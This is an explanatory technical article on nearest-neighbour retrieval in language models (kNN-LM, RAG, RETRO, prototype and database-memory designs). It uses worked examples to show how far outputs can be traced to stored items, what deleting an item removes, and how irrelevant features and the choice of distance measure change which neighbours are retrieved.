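# Nearest-neighbour retrieval as an interpretable memory for language models

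## Nearest neighbours, stored examples and spurious correlations

In nearest-neighbour retrieval, a system stores past examples with known answers, measures how far each one is from a new case, and uses the closest ones to decide or influence its answer. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, find the idea in the *Book of Optics*, where the scholar Alhazen used it in the early eleventh century to explain how people recognise what they see.

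Language models use the same lookup in two main forms. A kNN-LM mixes its own next-word probabilities with those implied by the k nearest stored contexts. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages and adds them to the model's input before it answers. In both cases a person can read the retrieved text, but that text may not explain the output, because distance also depends on features that have nothing to do with the right answer.

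### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) After "Dickens wrote", a good model puts a fair amount of probability on "Great" and "Oliver" and almost none on "carburettor". To write a longer text, the model picks a word, adds it to the context and repeats.

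Perplexity measures how well these probabilities fit text that the model did not train on. For each position, take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that in fact came next. Average these over the text, flip the sign and exponentiate:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t \mid c_t)\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the word at position $t$, $c_t$ is its context and $N$ is the number of words. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing at random among four words. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the kNN-LM, which cut the perplexity of a 247-million-parameter model on WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia text, from 18.65 to 16.12. The geometric-mean probability of the right word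 therefore rose from about 5.4% to 6.2%. Because perplexity averages over all the words, it can fall even if the lookup makes many individual predictions worse.

Before computing probabilities for the next word, the network turns the context into a representation, which is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers. In Khandelwal and colleagues' model, the vector had 1,024 numbers. Nobody chooses what the individual coordinates stand for, and most have no name. Contexts with similar continuations tend to have vectors that are close together. For example, "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" share only one word, but an English speaker would expect much the same words after both. The kNN-LM was based on the hypothesis that a network can learn to place such contexts together more easily than it can learn to predict the next word.

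The stored examples make up a datastore. Each entry has a key, the vector that the search compares with the new input's vector, and a value, which the search returns. In a kNN-LM, the key represents a context and the value is the word that followed it.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

The modern form of the nearest-neighbour rule comes from *Discriminatory Analysis* (Fix and Hodges, 1951), a report for the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine. The task is to decide which of two populations an observation came from, given samples from each. A statistician who knew the two probability densities would compare them at that point. Statisticians usually assumed a family of distributions, such as the normal, and estimated its parameters. Fix and Hodges wanted a procedure for cases where no such assumption is defensible. They proposed fixing a number k, drawing a region around the new point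 just large enough to hold k points from the two samples pooled, and counting how many came from each. If the samples are the same size and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the new point is assigned to the population with the larger count. As the samples grow, and k grows with them but more slowly, the decisions approach those of someone who knows the densities.

Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, studied the simplest case, in which a new point gets the label of its single nearest neighbour. They proved that with unlimited data this rule errs at most twice as often as the best possible rule. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, summarised the result by saying that the nearest neighbour contains half the classification information in an infinite sample set.

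With infinite examples, the nearest one matches the new case on everything, relevant or not, so the choice of distance hardly matters. A real datastore is finite, so its nearest entry differs from the new case in some way, and the choice of distance determines how. This is why Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice of features or distance "could make prediction impossible".

*k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) describes the method in two stages, finding the neighbours and then letting them vote. Suppose a system labels film reviews as positive or negative and represents each review by two counts, praise words and complaint words. The new review, "Spielberg's new film is dull", has no praise words and one complaint word. Its distance to a stored review is the sum of the differences between their counts.

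| Stored review | Label | Praise words | Complaint words | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dull evening. | negative | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Slow and dull. | negative | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Dull, despite a brilliant score. | negative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spielberg's new film is brilliant. | positive | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Spielberg's new film is moving. | positive | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With k set to 3, the top three reviews vote. All are negative, and so is the prediction, correctly.

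### The appeal of a precedent

A neural network's answer depends on millions or billions of weights, and listing them would not explain it. A nearest-neighbour system can instead show a similar stored example. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, note that people naturally reason by analogy, which makes this kind of explanation intuitively appealing. A person harmed by a decision can also contest it by arguing that the example is nothing like their own case.

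Some professions already reason from cases. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) compares example-based explanation with the practice of common-law lawyers, who cite earlier cases on the principle that similar cases deserve similar treatment. In 1999, according to *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020), Caruana and colleagues proposed producing case-based explanations for models that do not themselves work from cases. They expected doctors to find these explanations useful because medical training and practice emphasise evaluating cases.

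The comparison with legal precedent slightly overstates how well retrieved neighbours explain a prediction. A court's judgment usually states which facts mattered, whereas a retrieved neighbour has only a label and a distance. Lawyers also cite similar cases that were decided differently. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* stresses that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. Three retrieved negative reviews do not answer that question for a reader who expected the label "positive".

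### Spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is a pattern that often appears with a particular answer in the training data but does not determine it. The standard example comes from natural language inference (NLI). An NLI system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "neutral" if it might be true, and "contradiction" if it is definitely false.

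In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) examined how crowd workers had written the hypotheses in SNLI, a large NLI dataset. Each worker read an image caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Negation is a quick way to contradict a sentence, and enough workers used it that words like "nobody", "no" and "never" became strong signs of contradiction. The researchers then trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on the hypotheses alone, so it could not judge whether they followed from the premises. It still labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always guessing the most common label scores 34.3%. On a second dataset,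 MultiNLI, it reached about 53% against 35%.

Yet "not" does not settle the matter. "The woman is not asleep" contains the word and follows from the caption.

Researchers disagree about which correlations count as spurious. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) collects several definitions, from features that correlate with the answer without causing it to features that work on particular examples but fail in general. *Competency Problems* (2021) makes the broadest claim, that any correlation between a single word and a label is suspect because meaning lies in combinations of words. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that almost every word correlates with some label, and concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject.

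In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) make the most useful distinction for retrieval, between a feature's probability of necessity and its probability of sufficiency. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if someone replaced the feature with something else that fits the sentence. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" in an NLI contradiction often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because removing it may remove the contradiction but adding it doesn't guarantee one. They define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, so both features count as spurious.

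Even so, a model should ignore the name, but it has to use "not" together with the rest of the sentence. In experiments with the language model RoBERTa-large, removing a necessary feature from the representation significantly hurt performance. Similarly, a distance measure that ignored "not" would wrongly place "is taking money" right beside "is not taking money".

### Traceability, faithfulness and legibility

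"Does the retrieved example explain the output?" runs together three questions that need separate evidence.

An output is traceable if someone can assign part of it exactly to specific stored items. The film example meets this test because each of three reviews supplied one vote. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) describes a neural classifier with the same property on a larger scale. Its prediction is a weighted combination of training examples, so the full list of examples and weights explains the prediction completely, while a list of only the closest few explains it approximately. In a kNN-LM, part of the probability comes from the network's own parameters, and that part can't be traced to any stored item.

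An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output. A RAG system can list every passage in its input, but the model may have given the same answer without them. Su and colleagues tried to guarantee faithfulness by design. They took the representations of trained language models (BART-large, DeBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large) and used a simple classifier, such as k nearest neighbours, to make the final decision. On toxic-speech detection and NLI, performance was largely comparable to that of the original networks. As Su and colleagues make clear, the neighbours faithfully explain only the new classifier's vote, because the original network can reach a different label in a different way. They also note that if the classifier uses many neighbours but the user sees only a few, the majority among those few can differ from the majority that decided the label.

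Even a faithful list of the neighbours that contributed to a prediction does not explain why they were near. Legibility is whether a person can see from a retrieved item why it matters. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a user who cannot understand why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other. Neither legibility nor faithfulness guarantees the other. A passage on the right topic may look like the source of an answer but have played no part in it, while a stored sentence that determined the next word may look to a reader like a random line from an encyclopaedia.

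### One distance behind the prediction and the explanation

The film system now gets two more features, whether a review names Spielberg and whether it calls the film new. Neither indicates whether the reviewer liked the film. Each mismatch adds 1 to the distance, so the five distances in the table become 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2. The three nearest reviews are now "A dull evening" and the two positive reviews of Spielberg's new film. By two votes to one, the system labels "Spielberg's new film is dull" as positive, and it displays those two positive reviews as its evidence.

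The same ranking produced both the prediction and the explanation, so they went wrong together. *Rule-based Machine Learning Methods for Functional Prediction* calls irrelevant features a major problem for nearest-neighbour methods, because these methods cannot determine which features should get more weight. A trained network does learn a kind of weighting, but from data that contain spurious correlations. If famous directors mostly received praise in the training reviews, their names helped to predict the label, so training favoured keeping those names in the representation.

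The wrong answer in the example can be traced fully to the two Spielberg reviews that swung the vote, and anyone can see the phrase they share. Chen and Shah count this as a strength of the method, because a practitioner can look up the neighbours of misclassified cases and learn which features to fix. But this requires already knowing the right label. A user who came to the system for the answer sees neighbours that mostly agree with it, because the majority among them determined the prediction. With 1,024 unnamed coordinates in place of the example's four named features, the director's name is also just one of many things that two texts may have in common, and reading them side by side cannot establish which of those things made them neighbours.

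## What each design lets a reader trace

A kNN-LM adds its neighbours' contribution after the network has finished computing, so a reader can use simple arithmetic to work out how much each stored entry added to the final probability. Other designs feed stored text into the network earlier, and the network then blends it with everything else. How much of an output a reader can trace depends largely on when the stored material enters. That timing also affects what happens when someone deletes a stored item because it is wrong, private or out of date.

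### How a kNN-LM predicts a word

Building the datastore takes one pass over a collection of text with a trained network, which stays unchanged. At each position, the system saves the vector $f(c_i)$ of the preceding context $c_i$ as the key, $k_i$, and the next word as the value, $v_i$. In their main experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues ran this pass over the same WikiText-103 text the network was trained on, which gave them about 103 million entries, one per token. For the key, they used the input to the last layer's feed-forward block, one of several vectors the network computes before making a prediction.

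Each key summarises far more text than a reader would want to see. In the WikiText-103 datastore, every position had at least 1,536 tokens of text before it, which is several pages. A reader who looks at the last sentence of a stored context sees only the end of what its key summarises.

To predict a word, the system computes $f(x)$ for the new context $x$ and searches for the $k$ closest keys. Khandelwal and colleagues set $k$ to 1,024. Comparing the query with all 103 million keys would be slow, so they used FAISS, an open-source search library, which grouped the keys into 4,096 clusters and searched only the 32 whose centres were closest to the query. This search can miss close keys in other clusters. The trace is still exact, because the entries it returns are the only ones that affect the prediction, but they may not be the true nearest neighbours.

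The system then turns distances into probabilities. Write $\mathcal{N}$ for the set of retrieved entries and $d$ for the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between two vectors' coordinates. The neighbours' probability for a word $y$ is

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N},\, v_i = y} \exp(-d(k_i, f(x)))}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} \exp(-d(k_i, f(x)))}$$

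An entry one unit further away counts for a little over a third as much. A word that occurs several times among the neighbours collects the weight of every occurrence, and a word that does not occur gets zero. (Which distance works best is a matter for the next section.)

The final step mixes this with the network's own prediction:

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

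The interpolation weight λ is the same for every word, and developers tune it on held-out text. On WikiText-103 the best value was 0.25. It was 0.65 when Khandelwal and colleagues used a datastore of books to help a network trained on Wikipedia predict books.

Khandelwal and colleagues took the kNN-LM's mixing step from a 2017 neural cache by Grave and colleagues, which searched all the vectors it had computed for earlier text to adapt to a new subject. The group's continuous cache, from the same year, searched only the current document, which made it easier to repeat a rare name from a few paragraphs back. The kNN-LM searches stored training text instead.

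### A worked example

Suppose the context is "The capital of Australia is". The network alone gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.45 and "Canberra" 0.40, with the remaining 0.15 spread over other words. The search returns three neighbours (all invented for this example), and λ is 0.25.

| Stored context | Next word | Squared distance | exp(−distance) | Share of $p_{\text{kNN}}$ | Share × λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
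| Parliament meets in the Australian capital, | Canberra | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.506 | 0.127 |
| The largest city in Australia is | Sydney | 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.307 | 0.077 |
| The Australian War Memorial stands in | Canberra | 2.0 | 0.135 | 0.186 | 0.047 |

Adding up the shares gives $p_{\text{kNN}}$ = 0.69 for "Canberra" and 0.31 for "Sydney". The mixture is then

$$p(\text{Canberra}) = 0.25 \times 0.69 + 0.75 \times 0.40 \approx 0.47$$
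$$p(\text{Sydney}) = 0.25 \times 0.31 + 0.75 \times 0.45 \approx 0.41$$

The lookup has flipped the answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra". Any λ above about 0.115 would have done the same.

The datastore contributed about 0.17 of the 0.47 probability of "Canberra", so about 37% of that probability is traceable to two named entries. The network's parameters contributed the other 0.30. The traceable fraction differs from word to word, although the datastore supplies exactly λ of the probability over the whole vocabulary, here 25%. If the network had given "Canberra" only 0.01, the same two entries would account for 96% of its final probability. They account for none of the probability of "Melbourne", which is not among the neighbours.

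The distances cannot be broken down in this way. The network computed the keys with parameters learned from its whole training text, and no stored entry explains why the War Memorial context lies at 2.0 rather than 5.0. The sentence about the largest city may be close because it mentions Australia, because it ends in "is", or because both contexts call for the name of a city. It contributes 0.077 of the probability of "Sydney" whichever reason is correct.

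With 1,024 neighbours instead of three, a full trace of one word can run to 1,024 lines, though in practice it is sometimes much shorter. In one example from Khandelwal and colleagues, several neighbours shared a three-word phrase with the query, but almost all the weight went to one entry.

### Retrieved text inside the network

Weinberger, Sun and Artzi (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, contrast the kNN-LM with RETRO, a 2022 model that retrieves neighbouring chunks of text and feeds them in through cross-attention. In cross-attention, the network computes a vector $u_j$ for each position in the retrieved chunks and scores each one against the vector $h$ for the position it is processing. It turns the scores into weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to one, and then adds the weighted vectors to $h$:

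$$h' = h + \sum_j \alpha_j u_j$$

This resembles the kNN-LM's weighted vote, but the sum is a vector in the middle of the network rather than a final probability. Later layers put $h'$ through many more steps, most of which do not preserve sums, so a chunk with a weight of 0.7 did not necessarily contribute 70% of the next word's probability. A reader of a RETRO output can list the retrieved chunks and their attention weights, but cannot divide the output among the chunks.

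RAG needs no change to the network. A retriever ranks the stored passages by their similarity to the question, the system puts the top few in front of the question, and the model processes everything as one input. The RAG system that Weinberger and colleagues built for comparison used BM25, which scores passages by the words they share with the question, and added the four best 100-word Wikipedia passages to the input.

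The list of sources is complete and readable, unlike in most of the designs below. It does not show how much each source contributed, for the same reason as in RETRO. Two passages may also state the same fact, and the model may have learned it in training as well. Any one of the three could then have been enough, so there is no obvious way to say how much came from a given passage. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, describe a case in which a RAG system retrieved documents containing the right answer but gave a wrong one. They attribute the error to distracting material in the same documents. A reader who had only the list of documents could not tell which of them had misled the model.

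### A network in place of the datastore

Storing a vector for every token takes a lot of space. Wei and colleagues report that a kNN-LM datastore for 5 billion tokens takes up 40 terabytes. They replaced it with a billion-parameter network that takes up 4 gigabytes.

Wei and colleagues first built an ordinary datastore and computed $p_{\text{kNN}}$ for every position in the training text, excluding each position's own entry so that it could not be retrieved as its own neighbour. They then trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network, to output the same distribution directly from the context vector $f(c)$. The training objective rewarded both matching the neighbours' distribution (with weight 0.4) and predicting the actual next word (with weight 0.6). Once trained, the MLP replaces $p_{\text{kNN}}$ in the mixture, and the system discards the datastore. Using Llama-2-7B and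 Mistral-7B-v0.3 as the main models, they reported that the resulting system produced its first token 5.6 times faster than a kNN-LM.

A model can reproduce a nearest-neighbour method's predictions without keeping any of the trace behind them. In the example above, a perfect imitation would output 0.69 for "Canberra" and 0.31 for "Sydney", and the mixture would again come to 0.47 and 0.41. A reader could still trace the 37% to a billion parameters, but no further, because the running system would no longer contain the two Canberra entries that the reader could have checked or disputed.

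### Facts in a database

The designs so far add a memory to a network that has already learned whatever it could from its training text. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the network from learning certain facts.

Zhao and colleagues represent each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769. They used GPT-4o to mark such facts in 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller annotator, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, on the results. The smaller model marked the rest of a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens, which produced a database of 54.6 million facts. In the training text, a database lookup comes just before each marked fact. For example, "Napoleon was born on" is followed by a query for Napoleon's birth date, the returned value, and then the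 date from the original sentence.

The training objective skips the returned values. With $m_t = 0$ for the tokens of a returned value and the marker that closes the lookup, and $m_t = 1$ for all others, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Training therefore rewards the network for writing the query and for continuing the sentence once the date is in its context, but not for predicting the date before the database supplies it.

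When the trained model produces a query while generating text, the system compares the query's vector with those of the stored entries and returns the value of a close match, rejecting any with a similarity below 0.6. This is still a nearest-neighbour search, so it can return the wrong entry. But the query is in words, so a reader can see that the model queried Napoleon's birth date and check whether the returned entry contains it. The trace identifies the entry and its value exactly, but it does not fully account for the finished sentence, because the network writes out the date itself and could in principle write a different one.

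When the model in *Co-LMLM* produces a marker that opens a fact, the system searches about 240 million spans of Wikipedia text, using the network's last-layer vector at that point instead of a written query. It inserts the closest span into the text, and the model continues from there. During training, Weinberger and colleagues paired each marked span with a question that it answers and moved the two vectors closer together, so that the search would match the information needed at that point in the sentence.

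Vector queries gave more accurate results than queries in words. Weinberger and colleagues also trained a version that writes out a question before each lookup. With 360 million parameters and the same web training text, it scored 38.5 on T-REx, a test in which the model completes factual statements, and 7.5 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The version with vector queries scored 54.5 and 21.7. But a written question gives a reader at least some idea of why the search returned a particular span, which the vector does not.

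A reader also has nothing to trace when a limited-memory model skips the lookup. When Weinberger and colleagues forced a lookup before every answer, the T-REx score of a 360-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia rose from 47.4 to 53.0. So in normal use the model must sometimes have answered from its weights alone when a lookup would have helped.

### Prototypes in the prediction

PRISM builds the trace into the network's last step. In *Prototype Language Models* (July 2026), Ley, Nguyen and colleagues trained the network together with a bank of vectors called prototypes, each of which stands for a recurring kind of context.

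An ordinary language model ends by multiplying its final vector $z$ by a matrix $W$. This gives one raw score, called a logit, for every word in the vocabulary, and the model then exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities. PRISM compares $z$ with every prototype $p_i$ by the angle between them (cosine similarity), keeps only the closest few, and uses the similarities $a_i$ as weights. Whatever the weighted prototypes fail to reproduce goes into a residual, $r = z - \sum_i a_i p_i$. Because multiplication by $W$ preserves sums, the logits split exactly:

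$$\ell = Wr + \sum_i a_i\,(W p_i)$$

Each prototype therefore adds a definite amount to each word's score. Ley and colleagues illustrate this with a 124-million-parameter version trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. For the sentence "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little", one prototype mainly supports "bit", as in "a little bit". A second supports "help" and "work", a third "love" and "care", and a fourth "help", "love" and "patience". Twelve other active prototypes and the residual contribute the rest of the scores.

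The exactness applies to logits, not probabilities. Adding to a logit multiplies the word's odds, so if one prototype adds 1 to the score of "help" and another adds 2, no particular fraction of the final probability can be attributed to either. A kNN-LM can attribute 0.127 of a probability to one entry because it adds the entries' contributions after exponentiating.

Nor are the prototypes stored examples. They start as random vectors and move during training, under an objective that pulls each one towards the nearest vectors in the text and pulls those vectors towards it. Ley and colleagues describe the result as cluster centres. Earlier prototype networks for images had a step that replaced each prototype with its nearest training example, and PRISM leaves it out, because a single example has only one next word while a context usually allows many. The trace thus has two links of different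 strength. The step from an output to its prototypes is exact. The step from a prototype to training text is a search for contexts close to it, and many positions that also shaped the prototype never appear in the list. (Ley and colleagues also score training positions with an influence function restricted to the prototypes, a method that a later section takes up.)

A reader cannot trace the residual, so it matters how much the model relies on it. When Ley and colleagues removed it from the TinyStories model, the average log loss rose by 0.64, equivalent to perplexity rising from about 3.5 to 6.6. Removing the prototypes instead raised the loss by 8.1 and left the model useless. The model's predictions on these simple stories therefore depended mostly, but not entirely, on the prototypes.

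Adding prototypes to an already trained network worked less well than training them along with the network. On a scale where 1 means every prototype lies right beside a real context vector, the prototypes trained with the network scored 0.99, while the best of the added ones scored 0.47.

Ley and colleagues trained versions with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters on ordinary web text. By their own measurements, after 10 billion training tokens each, these matched conventional models of the same size or came within 2.5 percentage points in average accuracy on seven benchmarks. On one of the two web collections, the 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM was still 2.9 points behind the conventional model after 20 billion tokens, and it needed 50 billion to reach the level that the conventional model had reached with 10 billion.

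### Similar training text beside the prediction

The company Guide Labs, where two of PRISM's four authors work, described Steerling-8B in August 2026. The model has 8 billion parameters and displays training text next to its outputs. Its final step, presented in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), is much like PRISM's but uses concepts instead of prototypes. Each logit is the exact sum of contributions from more than 33,000 labelled concepts, a larger set of unlabelled ones, and a residual.

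A separate process retrieves the training text after the model has written its output. It averages the model's internal vectors over a chunk of the output, and a small network converts that average into the vector space of a different model, which was used to index the training text. A nearest-neighbour search then returns the training chunks with the highest cosine similarity, along with their sources.

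None of these chunks took part in the computation. Madsen and colleagues list training data among the things Steerling-8B attributes its output to, but when they explain the method, they call it a proxy for influence and not "a faithful or causal account". They chose it because estimating what the model would have done without a given example would take too much compute at this size. A retrieved chunk may well have influenced the output, since it is training text on a similar subject, but the search provides no evidence that it did. A RAG passage was at least in the model's input, and a kNN-LM entry measurably changed a probability.

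### What deletion removes

Deleting a stored item has very different effects in these systems.

| Design | What deletion takes away | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | the entry's vote | anything that the network learned from the same text |
| RETRO and RAG | the passage, for all later searches | other passages with the same content, and the network's own knowledge |
| MLP Memory | nothing, as there are no entries | everything, until someone retrains the MLP |
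| Limited-memory models | the value that a lookup would return | facts that reached the weights anyway |
| PRISM | a prototype's effect on the logits | the training text's effect on the rest of the network |
| Steerling-8B | the chunk's place in the list of similar texts | the output, unchanged |

Even in the most traceable design, an entry's share of an output can differ from how much the output would change without it. In the Canberra example, deleting the Parliament entry leaves one neighbour for each city. If the next nearest entry is too far away to matter, "Sydney" now has 0.62 of $p_{\text{kNN}}$, and the answer changes back to "Sydney", with 0.49 in the mixture to 0.39 for "Canberra". The trace assigned 0.127 to the deleted entry, but "Canberra" loses only 0.08, because the weights of the remaining neighbours increase so that they still sum to 1.

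Zhao and colleagues mark the kNN-LM, RAG and RETRO as not supporting unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a model. This is right when the network trained on the text in the datastore, since deleting entries does not change the network's own probability of 0.40 for "Canberra", but it is too strong as a general rule. In one experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a network on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it a datastore of nearly 3 billion. More than nine-tenths of the entries came from text the network had never trained on, so after one of those is deleted, nothing of that passage remains in the weights. The same is true of a RAG system that searches a company's private files. The fact may still survive if it also appears in another document.

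Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. Starting from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they built a limited-memory model of these authors and then deleted the database entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the edited model from one that had never seen the deleted data. The edited model also kept its performance on everything else, whereas NPO, a leading method that removes knowledge by further training, reduced that performance. Weinberger and colleagues reported the same outcome for Co-LMLM.

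These are good results for an awkward problem, but invented authors are an easy case because they appeared only in the fine-tuning data, all of which went through the masked training. Facts about the real world recur in many wordings, and the mask hides a fact only where the annotator marked it. Both groups also switched off the whole database and tested the network alone. T-REx measures the percentage of statements completed correctly, and FactScore measures the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports.

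| Model | Test | With database | Without | Ordinary model of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 382M | T-REx | 58.1 | 38.5 | 52.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 382M | FactScore | 31.9 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M | T-REx | 47.4 | 27.4 | 46.3 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M | FactScore | 34.2 | 18.7 | 10.0 |

The drops show that the models rely on their databases, and Weinberger and colleagues take them as proof that knowledge has moved out of the weights. For judging deletion, however, the scores without the database matter more than the drops. With every database entry removed, Zhao and colleagues' model still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements, about three-quarters of the ordinary model's score, though some of those may be easy guesses. On FactScore, Co-LMLM without its database beat the ordinary model, though a model can raise that score by making safer claims. Zhao and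 colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the network. Someone who deletes a single real-world fact from the database therefore can't assume that the model has lost it.

PRISM has no entries to delete, so Ley and colleagues suppressed prototypes. They used a keyword filter to pick out 86 of the 16,384 prototypes that favoured sexual vocabulary, and counteracted their contributions while the model generated text. Across 50,000 pairs of outputs, a second language model rated sexual content on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average fell from 0.67 to 0.15 with almost no change in text quality. The intervention went further than deletion, because it subtracted each active prototype's contribution five times. Subtracting it once would have cancelled it, so the other four subtractions turned the prototype's support for a word into a penalty four times as large.

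Ley and colleagues describe the method as "effectively removing the impact of given data subsets", which overstates what the design can do. A prototype gathers a pattern from many documents, so suppressing it weakens the pattern for all of them and can't target a single document. The documents also trained the layers below the prototypes, and suppressing a prototype leaves those layers unchanged. Ley and colleagues note that retraining without some of the data could change those layers, and therefore which prototypes become active, but they leave the retraining experiments to future work.

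## How irrelevant features and the choice of distance change the nearest neighbour

Every design in the previous section that searches stored items ranks them by closeness. Two systems with the same vectors and datastore can rank the items differently if they measure closeness differently, and would then show readers different evidence for the same prediction.

### Three measures of closeness

Write $q$ for the query's vector and $x$ for a stored key. Retrieval systems mostly use squared Euclidean distance, the inner product or cosine similarity:

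$$\|q-x\|^2=\sum_i (q_i-x_i)^2 \qquad q\cdot x=\sum_i q_i x_i \qquad \cos(q,x)=\frac{q\cdot x}{\|q\|\,\|x\|}$$

The kNN-LM's formula uses squared Euclidean distance, where a smaller value means the vectors are closer. The inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, and a larger value means closer. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, where a vector's length $\|x\|$ is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. It depends only on the angle between the vectors and reaches 1 when they point the same way.

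For the query (1, 0), each measure picks a different winner from the same three candidates.

| Candidate | Inner product | Squared Euclidean distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | **5** | 41 | 0.707 |
| (1, 0.3) | 1 | **0.09** | 0.958 |
| (4, 0.4) | 4 | 9.16 | **0.995** |

The inner product ranks (5, 5) first because it is long, although it points 45 degrees away from the query. Euclidean distance ranks (1, 0.3) first because it lies very close to the query. Cosine similarity ranks (4, 0.4) first because its direction is within six degrees of the query's, although it is four times as long.

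Whether cosine distance is suitable depends on what a vector's length represents. If the coordinates count praise and complaint words, a long review has a longer vector than a short one with the same opinion, and cosine distance correctly ignores this difference. If length reflects how strongly the reviewer felt, cosine distance cannot distinguish strong praise from mild approval.

A short identity connects the measures:

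$$\|q-x\|^2=\|q\|^2+\|x\|^2-2\,q\cdot x$$

The term $\|q\|^2$ is the same for every candidate. If all the keys also have the same length, all three measures give the same ranking. Most current retrievers scale their vectors to length one, so the choice of measure does not affect the ranking, but scaling discards any information in the length. The kNN-LM uses unscaled vectors, so the choice of measure matters there. The next section covers the measured effect of that choice.

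With unscaled vectors, the inner product can rank another vector above an exact copy of the query. In the table, a copy of the query (1, 0) would score only 1, while (5, 5) scores 5. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey, points out that some documents can never be the top result for any query. For example, a key halfway between two others always scores the average of their scores, so it can never beat both. An example stored under that key will never be the nearest neighbour, however relevant it is.

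### One irrelevant feature

Suppose the first coordinate determines the label and the second is irrelevant. The query is (0, 0). One stored point, (0.2, 3), has the same label as the query, and another, (1, 0.5), has a different label.

The same-label point is much closer on the relevant feature, but its squared distance is 0.04 + 9 = 9.04, against 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for the other point, so the nearest neighbour has the wrong label. Multiplying the second coordinate by 0.1 everywhere changes the squared distances to 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 and 1 + 0.0025 = 1.0025, which makes the same-label point the nearest. Any factor below about 0.33 would also do this.

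Rescaling of this kind can be as trivial as recording a review's length in pages instead of words, which adds no information.

### Many irrelevant features

A single irrelevant feature can change the nearest neighbour only if its scale is large, but many irrelevant features together can change it even when each has a small scale.

Let $a$ be the right candidate and $b$ a wrong one. On the relevant features, $a$ is closer to the query by 4 units of squared distance. The query and both candidates also have $m$ irrelevant coordinates, all independent and standard normal, which means that they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Coordinate $i$ changes the difference between the two squared distances by

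$$(q_i-a_i)^2-(q_i-b_i)^2=(a_i-b_i)(a_i+b_i-2q_i)$$

The first factor has variance 1 + 1 = 2, and the second has variance 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Their covariance is $\text{Var}(a_i)-\text{Var}(b_i)=0$, and because both are sums of the same independent normal variables, zero covariance means they are independent. The variance of a product of two independent variables with mean zero is the product of their variances, here 12. Summing over $m$ independent coordinates gives variance $12m$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{12m}$.

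At $m = 100$, the standard deviation is 34.6. The right candidate comes first whenever the random difference is below 4. For large $m$ the sum is roughly normal, so

$$P(a \text{ ranks first}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{12 \times 100}}\right)=\Phi(0.115)\approx 0.55$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. A coin toss would give 0.50. With 10 irrelevant coordinates the right candidate would come first about 65% of the time, and with 1,000 about 51%. To keep the same chance of success, the true advantage has to double each time the number of irrelevant coordinates quadruples.

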